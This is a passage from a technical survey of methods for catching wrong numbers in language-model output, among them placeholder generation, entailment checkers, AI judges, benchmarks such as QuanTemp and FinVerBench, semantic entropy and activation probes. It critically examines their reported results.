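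A user who opened the details behind the mark could notice the wrong year or indicator. Solatorio acknowledges that the method checks only the number and that users may mistake the mark for a guarantee of the whole statement. To catch a wrong year or indicator, a checker would also have to compare the indicator, entity and time in the claim with the words of the sentence.

Another gap is figures calculated from other figures, such as ratios and totals, which Solatorio leaves to future work. Harlow's 4% growth could get a mark only if the database had a separate claim for it.

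The paper does not report a measured trial. It mentions early experiments in which models tagged figures "with reasonable recall", but gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many figures would go untagged, how often models would choose the wrong claim, or whether the marks would help readers. If a model tagged few of its figures, most would appear unmarked even when they were correct.

### Linking figures to data during writing

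Torroba Hennigen and colleagues propose SymGen, in which the model writes a placeholder instead of a figure and a program inserts the value from the table. For Harlow, the model might write "operating profit, 2025", and the program would insert 118. The model therefore cannot miscopy the value, but it can still choose the wrong entry. It can also write a calculation, such as adding the points from two quarters to get a half-time score.

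In the basketball test, more than 99% of SymGen's references pointed to the right entry, compared with 35% to 46% of those found by searching for matching values. This suggests that a model can cite the right entry as it writes a number, but that a program cannot easily identify the entry afterwards from the number alone.

Weaker models had trouble writing placeholders. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% with ordinary text to 66% with placeholders, while GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%. The words around a correct figure can also be wrong. For example, a report could contain both teams' correct scores and still name the wrong winner.

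The researchers also tested whether the references help people find errors. They asked 60 people to check basketball reports, some of which contained a planted error that changed a value by at most two. In half of the reports, readers could point at a number to see which entry it came from. This made them 20% faster on average but no better at finding errors. This result is a reason to be cautious about Proof-Carrying Numbers, which also relies on readers to notice when a figure comes from the wrong entry.

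Google's DataGemma models get their figures from Data Commons, a large public collection of statistics. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) describes two methods. In Retrieval Interleaved Generation, the model writes a question for the database next to each statistic, and other software turns the question into a query and retrieves the value. This gives the application both the model's figure and the official one. In Retrieval Augmented Generation, a model identifies the variables in the user's question, software retrieves their values and adds them to the prompt, and another model writes the answer. That model can still miscopy a value or attach it to the wrong thing.

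Both methods depend on finding the right variable, which is much harder in Data Commons than in Harlow's table. According to *Data Commons* (2023), the collection would have more than 160,000 columns as a single table, too many to describe in a prompt. Many questions also concern a broad topic that several variables cover. For instance, a model may write that a county's unemployment rate is 5%, but a database may have separate rates for different months and age groups. A query that picks the wrong rate could flag a correct figure or confirm a false one.

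## Can entailment models and AI judges catch a wrong number?

Entailment models and AI judges can catch most simple substitutions if they have a passage that gives the correct number. In an October 2026 study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 90% of claims in which researchers had replaced a correct number with a random one. Systems do worse when they first have to find the evidence, and some judges also flag almost every correct document.

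### How an entailment model compares two texts

An entailment model takes a source passage and a sentence to check, and gives a probability to each of three labels: the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It learns from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labeled, such as SNLI and MNLI. A checker can flag a sentence when the most probable label is "contradict" or, more strictly, when it is anything other than "support".

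This approach can handle differences in wording that a search for matching values can't, such as "all three vehicles" for a "three-car" crash. But it is weak at checking numbers. Suppose a news story reports that Harlow Foods will cut its workforce by 10%, and a summary uses the same sentence but with 8%. A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of support will probably accept the summary.

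The model can't simply learn that different numbers contradict each other either, because the right label depends on the words around them.

| Source | Sentence to check | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow will cut 10% of its jobs | Harlow will cut 8% of its jobs | Contradict |
| Harlow will cut 10% of its jobs | Harlow will cut at least 8% of its jobs | Support |
| Harlow will cut up to 10% of its jobs | Harlow will cut 8% of its jobs | Neutral |
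| Harlow will cut 10% of its jobs | Harlow will cut 8% of its jobs in Europe | Neutral |
| Harlow will cut 800 of its 10,000 jobs | Harlow will cut 8% of its jobs | Support |

In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) tested nine published entailment models on quantities. On average, the models did no better than a program that always gives the most common label. The researchers also built a system that extracts the quantities and compares them symbolically. It beat the best of the nine by 24.2% on numerical reasoning but did 8.1% worse on verbal reasoning. Those models are now old, but the result explains why later researchers tried training checkers specifically on wrong numbers.

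### How FACTOID made its training data

Rawte and colleagues built FACTOID to train a checker that would find hallucinations better than ordinary entailment models do. They started with HILT, their earlier collection of annotated news text written by language models. For "bothersome numbers", they made new examples in four steps:

1. They took 7,275 sentences that annotators had marked as containing a number error. These are the number errors from HILT's true prompts only.
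2. They found the numbers with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and changed them at random within a stated range of ±20%.
3. They used a language model to paraphrase the results, so that the wording changed as well as the number.
4. They paired the new sentences with the originals as examples of contradiction.

This produced 40,740 further negative pairs. Across all four types of hallucination, FACTOID has 230,440 negative pairs, plus about 1.94 million positive pairs made from sentences without marked errors. A human annotator reviewed the generated pairs, and the researchers discarded 20% of them. One discarded pair was "Mark ate an apple" and "An apple was eaten by Mark", which do not contradict each other.

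The stated range does not match the published example. In the original sentence, Twitter would cut its workforce by 8%, and the altered versions change this to 10%, 4% and 2%. A limit of ±20% would allow only 6.4% to 9.6%. A limit of 20 percentage points would allow all three, but it would also allow a workforce cut of −12%.

A strict ±20% limit would cause other problems. It would rule out changing the "two" in "two touchdowns" to any other whole number, but allow the year 2013 to become any year from 1611 to 2415. The checker's training data would then include no altered small counts and many absurd dates.

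### What the labels mean

The 8% sentence was itself a hallucination, which the 2023 paper corrects to roughly 10%, so one of FACTOID's altered sentences agrees with the recorded fact. FACTOID correctly labels the pair as a contradiction, since 8% and 10% disagree, but the label doesn't show which sentence is false.

A checker trained on such pairs can learn to detect disagreement, which tests faithfulness but not factuality. The 2024 version of FACTOID raises this problem, noting that one hallucinated sentence can support another.

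### FACTOID's classifier and its results

The FACTOID model learns three tasks together: labeling a pair of sentences as support, contradiction or neutral, marking the span of words that conflict, and naming the type of hallucination. Training it to mark the conflicting words should make it less likely to label a pair based on how similar the sentences are overall.

The paper's main example is the text in which Barack Obama is president during the war in Ukraine. The classifier compares it with a White House document that quotes Joe Biden, gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 and marks the two names. For the type of error, it gives 0.74 to "temporal issue" and 0.06 to "bothersome number".

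| | Ordinary entailment | FACTOID's model |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary figure (invented person) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Place | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Bothersome number | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Temporal issue | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.665 |

The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy improvement of 40%, but the averages in the table differ by 34.5 percentage points, and the higher is slightly more than double the lower. The 2024 version gives 40% in its abstract and 30% in its list of contributions. For numbers alone, the gain is 44 percentage points.

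It is also unclear what the scores measure. About 88% of FACTOID's number pairs are positive, so a program that always answered "support" would be about 88% accurate on data with that mix. Both scores for numbers are far lower, so they may be the share of errors found, or the test data may have had a different mix. The paper gives only one score for each class and no false-alarm rate, so a reader can't tell how many correct figures the classifier would flag.

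Another reason for caution is that the scores in the 2025 version may not describe the models it names. The 2024 system used GPT-3 and a text encoder based on Mistral, while the 2025 system uses Llama 3 and a different encoder. All ten scores are the same, which is very unlikely for two different systems. The comparison of paraphrasing models also has the same nine numbers in both versions, but under different names. The scores listed for Pegasus, T5 and GPT-3 in 2024 are listed for Llama 3, Pegasus and GPT-4 in 2025.

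The low score for ordinary entailment is plausible in light of EQUATE. The size of FACTOID's improvement is much less certain.

### Ranking models with the classifier

Rawte and colleagues used the classifier to rank 15 language models by how much they hallucinate. Each model wrote text for 2,500 HILT prompts, and the classifier flagged the errors and sorted them by type. The researchers multiplied the number of flagged sentences of each type by a weight for that type, added the results, and divided by the total number of sentences. The resulting index runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more hallucination.

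Falcon had the worst score at 80, followed by GPT-2 at 78. GPT-4 scored 46, while T5 and T0, two much less capable models, had the best scores at 33 and 32. T5 probably scored better than GPT-4 on the same news prompts because it made fewer specific claims or because the classifier missed more of its errors, not because it was more truthful.

The paper also reports that number errors were common in most models but notably rarer in XLNet and StableLM, for unclear reasons. These two models may have written fewer numbers. The index divides by the number of sentences, not the number of figures, so a model can improve its score by avoiding numbers. The classifier was trained on HILT, so it may be better at checking text about the news events in that dataset than text about new ones.

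### Testing judges with altered claims

More recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, altered the numbers in real claims that fact-checkers had rated true, and gave models evidence containing the correct values. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test with newer models and trained some small ones to do better.

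In one example, the figure in the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 was changed to "six percent", while the evidence still gave 3.5%. An untrained model accepted both versions.

The table shows results from the 2026 study. A good judge would have a high score in every column.

| Judge | True claims accepted | Random number rejected | Changed number in words or digits rejected | Added minus sign rejected | Hidden number rejected |
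|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 90% | 86% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 92% | 86% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86% | 87% | 70% | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on ordinary claims | 96% | 13% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, also trained on altered claims | 93% | 99.5% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The fourth column covers changes to both a number's value and its form, such as "3.5%" to "six percent". For the last column, the researchers replaced the digits with "#" symbols and expected the judge to reject the claim.

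GPT-5.4 Pro's average over all the altered claims was 74%, compared with 98% for the Qwen model in the last row. Much of that gap comes from the claims with hidden numbers. A claim with "###" in place of a percentage is incomplete, but it doesn't contain a wrong number, and a judge could reasonably treat the symbols as a blank. Without those cases, the averages are roughly 87% and 97%.

GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the true claims in their original form, so some of its success with altered numbers may come from a general tendency to reject claims. Even so, having the evidence appears to help a lot. In the Nikkei test, which gave no source, GPT-5.4 found only 38.8% of the planted errors, although it also had to find wrong names and mark the exact words.

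### How training can help or hurt

The fourth row of that table shows that ordinary training can make a judge worse. After training on real claims and their evidence, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly all true claims but also about nine in ten altered ones. Real claims that fact-checkers rate true probably differ from false ones in topic and style. A model can learn those differences without comparing any numbers, and then it will accept a true-sounding claim whatever its number.

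Adding altered claims to the training data solved this problem, at least for the kinds of alteration in the test. Aarnes and Setty also tried leaving one kind out of the training data at a time. The model still rejected 94% of simple random replacements when it had not trained on them. It did much worse when the omitted kind changed the number's format, as with hidden numbers (13%), changes between words and digits (62%) and added minus signs (67%).

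A judge also has to accept correct numbers in other forms. NumPert rewrote some figures without making them false, such as "25 percent" as "between 20 and 30 percent". Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning turned off, accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% of those with a correct range. GPT-5 accepted 76% and 73%. A newspaper that used Gemini in this setting as a checker would get many warnings about acceptable rounding.

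Including examples of altered claims in a judge's instructions can make it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the claims with an added minus sign when given such examples, up from 59% without them. Its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%.

### When the system has to find the evidence

Aarnes and Setty gave every judge the right evidence. In practice, a system usually has to search for evidence and may find pages that are irrelevant or contradictory. The claims in both of their studies come from QuanTemp, a 2024 benchmark for this harder task. It has more than 15,000 claims from 45 fact-checking organizations and a searchable collection of about 423,000 pieces of evidence.

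In the English data, 47% of the claims are about statistics, 27% about dates and times, 15% about intervals and 11% about comparisons. QuanTemp found that small entailment models trained to interpret quantities, and then trained further on the task, did better than large language models. That result predates the current models.

QuanTemp became the basis for a contest at CheckThat!, an annual event on automated fact-checking. Systems label each claim as true, false or conflicting. According to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, "conflicting" covers claims whose evidence is ambiguous, contradictory or only partly supportive. The organizers rank teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

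*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ten English entries. The winner, LIS, scored 59.54%, and the next best team 55.70%. Only LIS beat the organizers' earlier baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The last team scored 25.57%, the score a program would get by labelling every claim false.

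LIS also won in the other two languages, with 50.34% in Spanish and 96.15% in Arabic. The Arabic data had no conflicting claims, which probably explains much of the higher score there. A false number inside a partly true claim is harder to judge than a claim that is entirely true or false.

These scores don't directly show how often systems miss a wrong number, because QuanTemp includes claims that contain a number but may be false for another reason. One of the organizers' examples is the claim that a man in a "justice for Breonna Taylor" shirt killed three men in a bar for retired police officers. That claim could be false because of the shirt even if the number of deaths is right.

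### The 2026 contest

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers changed the task for 2026. GPT-4o mini writes 20 chains of reasoning about each training claim, each with a verdict. Teams train a second model to rank such chains by usefulness and then choose a final verdict. The score combines macro-F1 with recall at five, the share of the useful chains ranked in the top five.

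Recall at five can be low even when the ranking is perfect. If 15 of 20 chains reach the right verdict, only five of those 15, or 33%, can fit in the top five.

Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report a macro-F1 of 58.98% and recall at five of 24.77% for their best English system. Its F1 was 88.77% on false claims but only 12.74% on conflicting ones. The F1 scores for the three classes average 57.98%, a point below the reported macro-F1, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The 2026 contest used new test data, so these results are not directly comparable with LIS's.

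### Does it help to split a claim?

Many fact-checking systems split a complex claim into smaller statements or questions. If a sentence contains a price, a date and a percentage, separate checks can show which figure is wrong. Splitting can also help a search engine find evidence for each part.

Rawte and colleagues object that splitting destroys the connections between facts. They asked a model to split the sentence about Obama and Ukraine, and it returned "US President Barack Obama" as the subject, "declared" as the action and a statement that the US would not send troops. None of the pieces includes the claim that Obama was president during the war, so a checker could approve them all and miss the error.

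That example is a bad split because the pieces are fragments, and the first two can't be checked. A better split would include "Barack Obama was US president during the war in Ukraine", which is false. Each piece containing a figure needs to state exactly what the figure refers to. "Harlow's operating profit in 2025 was $96 million" can be checked on its own, but "Operating profit was $96 million" can't, because it was true of Harlow Foods in 2024 and false in 2025.

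The objection is stronger for claims about a relationship, such as a player being the "only other" one to score ten points. A system that checked each player's total separately would still have to combine the results.

In the 2026 contest, Sinha and Shrestha used a small Llama model to split each English claim into at most two parts, then averaged their system's scores for the whole claim and the parts. Macro-F1 fell from 58.98% to 55.79%, and recall at five fell from 24.77% to 23.57%. They concluded that splitting added noise.

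Much of the loss may come from the training method, which gave every part of a claim the same verdict as the whole. The parts of a true claim should also be true, but a false claim often has a true part. For example, if a claim says that a bridge opened in 1931 and cost $9 million, and only the cost is wrong, the system would be taught that the opening date is false too. The results fit this explanation, since the F1 for true claims fell from 72.42% to 64.68% while the scores for the other two labels rose slightly.

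However, earlier research cited by Sinha and Shrestha found that splitting claims makes fact-checking more reliable, though the benefit depends heavily on how well they are split. LIS, the 2025 winner, used a reasoning model to turn claims into questions, then searched for evidence with both the questions and the claim. V and colleagues credit this better splitting for part of its success, but LIS also used a different search method and a larger trained model than some rivals.

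The questions have to cover the figures in the claim. V and colleagues give the example of a claim that US discretionary spending rose by "20-some percent" in two years, or more than 80% with the stimulus included. The first two questions they split it into are whether spending rose and whether the increase excludes the stimulus. A system could answer yes to both without checking either percentage.

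Splitting a sentence into parts also gives a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct statements and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one part of a correct six-part sentence about 26% of the time.

### Can AI judges find errors in financial statements?

FinVerBench, Panda's benchmark on financial statements, tests whether a judge can detect conflicting figures within a document without a separate source. The statements come from the annual filings of 43 large US companies, and each altered set contains one planted error, ranging in size from 0.5% to 20% or more.

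Some errors make the figures within one financial statement fail to add up. Others make two statements disagree, such as when net income differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement, or make figures inconsistent with the previous year's. The benchmark has 1,985 sets of statements. Panda compared the models on 105 of them, 62 with an error and 43 without, and gave the models a list of relationships to check.

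| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 and six other models | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Program with fixed checks | 52% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 61% |

The seven models in the third row flagged every set of statements, so their answers don't show which sets contain errors. They still have a higher F1 than the program, which found half the errors with no false alarms. Flagging everything produces a high F1 when more than half the documents contain an error, as they do here. Real filings have no planted errors and few mistakes, so the program would be much more useful there.

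Panda examined 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences that were not errors, so bad arithmetic was not the main cause. For Cisco, the model correctly added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion consisted of other assets that the simplified statement did not list.

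The test probably encouraged this mistake, because Panda's instructions told the models to check simplified sums and the statements left out items that those sums needed. An accountant given the same page might also have questioned the gap. The models were poorly calibrated under this one set of instructions, and different instructions might considerably reduce the false alarms.

Adding more rules to the program also led to false alarms. With 15 relationships that always hold in the clean data, the program found 53% of the errors in the full benchmark and raised no false alarms. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including ones with missing items, it found every error but also flagged every clean statement.

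Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record on clean statements is also uncertain, because there were only 43 of them. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. If 10 of 1,000 company statements contained an error, a judge that found 79% of errors and flagged 8% of clean statements would catch about 8 errors and raise about 79 false alarms.

### Does the size of the error matter?

Claude Sonnet 4 found even the errors below 1% in the main test, partly because they produced unusual decimals. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. The model sometimes cited these decimals in its explanations.

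Rounding the altered figures removed these traces, which helps explain why Claude then found only 79% of the errors. Qwen 3 235B fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%. These rates combine errors of all sizes, so they don't show how large a realistic error must be before a judge notices it. The smallest errors may be impossible to identify. On an item of $100 million, a 0.5% error is $500,000, no more than the rounding in a statement given to the nearest million.

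The program with fixed checks missed errors because of their size only when they fell within its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it found about the same share of small and large errors, because detection depended on whether it checked the affected relationship. Raising the tolerance to 1% cut its overall detection rate from 53% to 39%, and raising it to 5% cut the rate to 22%.

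## Can a wrong number be spotted without a source?

Even without a source, a program can often spot a number that a language model guessed by measuring the model's uncertainty. It is much less likely to spot a wrong number that the model would give every time. In the Nikkei test, models looked for errors in finished articles. The methods below instead measure uncertainty about a figure from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or activations, which are the internal values a model computes as it processes text.

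Most studies score these methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Scoring a number made of several tokens

The probability of a number is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the text before it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives this formula for whole answers. If a model writes that a bridge opened in 1931, its tokenizer might split the year into "19", "3" and "1". If those tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.30, the probability of the year is 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.30, or about 0.18.

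The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token, so long numbers look less certain than short ones. A checker can avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives 1931 a probability of 0.56 per token. But the near-certain "19" raises that average and masks the uncertainty about the last digit. Using only the least likely token gives 0.30, which shows that uncertainty.

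In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested the averaging method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as names and dates, of which 15% were wrong. The hallucination rate was 36.2% for numbers, 33.6% for nouns and 30.9% for proper nouns.

Token probability barely helped to find errors in biographies written by ChatGPT. Probabilities from Llama 3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.57, and even at the threshold with the best F1, only 18% of the flagged units were wrong. One likely reason is that Llama had not written the biographies, so its probabilities did not measure ChatGPT's uncertainty. The best of five methods, which focused on keywords and raised the score of words that depended on earlier suspicious ones, reached an AUROC of 0.78.

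### One value in several forms

A low token probability can also reflect uncertainty about how to write a number rather than about its value. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.35 to "1,200", 0.30 to "1200" and 0.25 to "1.2 thousand". The value has a total probability of 0.90, although no single form exceeds 0.35. Another model might give 0.35 to "1,200" and spread the rest over different values. A checker that scored only the written form would rate the two models' figures as equally doubtful.

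The remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent answers, which *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes for multiple-choice questions. For numbers, a program can first convert every form to the same unit. Yeh and colleagues tested a related method that uses an entailment model to compare alternatives for each token, but its AUROC was also 0.57. Comparing one token at a time may not help much with numbers, because "1,200" and "1.2 thousand" can both start with the token "1".

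A model's uncertainty can also come from wording that has nothing to do with the value. After "The bridge cost", it may give similar probabilities to "about" and a currency sign. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) separates this uncertainty among suitable tokens from the probability given to unsuitable ones, which is what matters for hallucination. A checker can't easily tell the two apart without the right answer.

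### Turning token probabilities into a range

For estimates, token probabilities can show how widely the model spreads probability across possible values. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) with questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models answered in powers of ten, and the reference answer to that question is 10¹³.

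Several models were asked for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time, but their ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also built ranges from the token probabilities, including powers of ten, most probable first, until their total probability reached the target.

| Target | Stated range contained the answer | Range from token probabilities contained it |
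|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The ranges derived from token probabilities were better calibrated than the stated ranges, probably in part because they were wider, but they were still overconfident at all three targets. On a score that also penalizes width, they did worse than the stated ranges at the 90% target and better at the other two. The researchers could test this method only on GPT-4o mini because the other companies did not provide enough token probabilities.

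### Asking the same question again

A checker without access to token probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced this method for detecting hallucinations. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai.

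*SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The model writes its main answer at a low temperature, which makes its choice of tokens less random, and then writes several more answers at a higher temperature. The score is close to 0 if the other answers agree with the main one and close to 1 if they don't. SelfCheckGPT has five ways to compare answers, including matching short runs of words and using an entailment model. Word matching seems risky for figures, because "She was born in 1934" and "She was born in 1943" differ by only one word.

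Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a related measure, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) lists its three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if an entailment model finds that each supports the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

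In the simplest version, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If all the answers are in one group, H is zero.

### A worked example with ten birth years

Suppose a program asks a model ten times when a minor composer was born, and the answers are scattered: 1931, 1932, 1934, 1934, 1936, 1937, 1939, 1941, 1942 and 1945. Eight years appear once, and each adds −0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.230, to the entropy. The year 1934 appears twice and adds −0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.322. The entropy is 8 × 0.230 + 0.322 = 2.16.

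In another case, nine answers are 1934 and one is 1935, so the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The score would be 0.94 for the scattered answers and 0.14 for the nearly unanimous ones.

An entailment model should treat 1934 and 1935 as different answers, because neither implies the other. The semantic entropy would be the same if the answers were 1934 and 1835. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) criticizes the measure for ignoring how similar the groups of answers are. When the answers are years, one solution is to group those that are within one year of each other.

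| Ten answers | Entropy, exact years | Entropy, neighboring years grouped | Gap between earliest and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2.16 | 1.75 | 14 years |
| Nearly unanimous | 0.33 | 0 | 1 year |
| Every year from 1931 to 1940, once each | 2.30 | 0 | 9 years |

Grouping puts the scattered answers into six groups, four with two answers and two with one. It also removes the only disagreement in the nearly unanimous set. That is reasonable if a year's error doesn't matter, but not if somebody needs the exact year.

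The last row shows how grouping can hide uncertainty. Each year is within one year of the next, so all ten fall into a single group, and the model appears certain when it is completely unsure. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a grouping method that avoids this by comparing each new answer with one representative of each group. Taking the years in order would then give five pairs and an entropy of 1.61, but a different order could give different groups. For figures, it may be simpler to measure how far apart the values are.

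### Improvements since 2024

Estimates based on ten sampled answers are often lower than a model's true uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to give any of 50 years, the true entropy is ln 50, or 3.91, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a newer estimator that corrects this bias.

Grouping mistakes also distort the result. If a program treats "1,200" and "1.2 thousand" as different answers, it overstates the disagreement. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), audits found that AI judges group short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and that most mistakes involved wordy refusals.

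Sampling also takes a lot of computation. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) instead calculate the entropy of the probabilities for the first meaningful token of a single answer. On 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method had an average AUROC of 0.820. Agreement between the main answer and ten samples scored 0.793, and asking the models how confident they were scored 0.700. The first-token method generated about one-eleventh as much text as the sampling method.

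The method probably works less well for many figures. All ten scattered birth years start with "19", so a model that writes one digit at a time could be almost certain of the first token while guessing the last two digits. Gabriel and Wang do not report separate results for numbers.

Long texts are harder to check than short answers, because one invented figure affects the next. A model that invents a birth year of 1934 for a composer can then confidently write that the composer was 26 in 1960. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones, using text from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858). A checker that looks for high entropy is therefore more likely to flag the first error than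 the ones that follow.

### Reading the model's activations

Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize errors from a model's activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag false names, dates, quantities and references as the model writes them.

They first had models write long answers with many specific details. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each detail as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. The probe reads the activations for each token at a layer near the end of the model, multiplies them by learned weights and converts the total into a probability:

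pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i, w and b are learned, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The score for a date or name is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the final "02" may be the only wrong part, so the training gradually shifts from using every token to using the highest-scoring one.

The researchers also trained a stronger version, a LoRA probe, which adds small trainable components to the model itself. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

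| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a threshold that flagged 10% of correct details in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the wrong ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy. To score a detail, the researchers cut the text off just before it and sampled ten continuations. After "She was born in", one continuation might give a year and another a city, and both could be true.

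The labels were also imperfect. In a test, Claude found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. Details it could not verify counted as false, so the probes may have partly learned to flag obscure facts.

### Results for numbers and dates

Obeso and colleagues found that the probes performed about equally well across the common types of detail in the test data, including dates. The mathematics test is a closer check on numbers, because its answers are numerical or algebraic. The probes did well on it although their training data contained no mathematics problems. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, semantic entropy and the simple probe both scored about 0.85.

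Other measures of a model's internal state work much better on some numerical tasks than on others. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best AUROC for the most severe errors was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. The most useful layers were around the 30th for mathematics and around the 15th for history and counting, so a method tuned on calculations might do poorly on historical figures.

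The probes in Obeso and colleagues' study transferred well between models. A probe applied to another model's text usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of one applied to its own model's text. Transfer between kinds of text depended on the direction. Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia questions as those trained on trivia, but probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

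Probes may also miss figures like those in the Mahomes sentence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that detectors based on internal states were significantly worse at catching errors linked to what a model had learned about the subject than errors with no such link. If the 286 yards came from another of Mahomes's Super Bowls, the error is probably harder for these detectors to catch.

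### When a model is consistently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give a wrong number with high confidence. If an outdated figure was common in its training data, the model may give it every time. A model can also repeatedly give one number for no factual reason, as Ansari's experiment with random numbers showed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two datasets.

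| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because an error the model repeats every time has an entropy of about zero. Correct answers can't score lower, and some score higher. Probes lost less accuracy, so activations seem to contain some information that repeated answers do not.

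Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. The researchers did not count numerical answers separately. The closest evidence for numerical estimates is that models' 99% confidence ranges missed the true answer about 35% of the time.

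The count also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives one wrong year a probability of 95% and another wrong year 5%, each as a single token. At a temperature of 1, 15 samples would all give the first year about 46% of the time. At 0.5, the setting in the study, the first year's probability rises to 99.7%, and all 15 samples would give it about 96% of the time. So for some self-consistent errors, the samples would probably disagree at a higher temperature.

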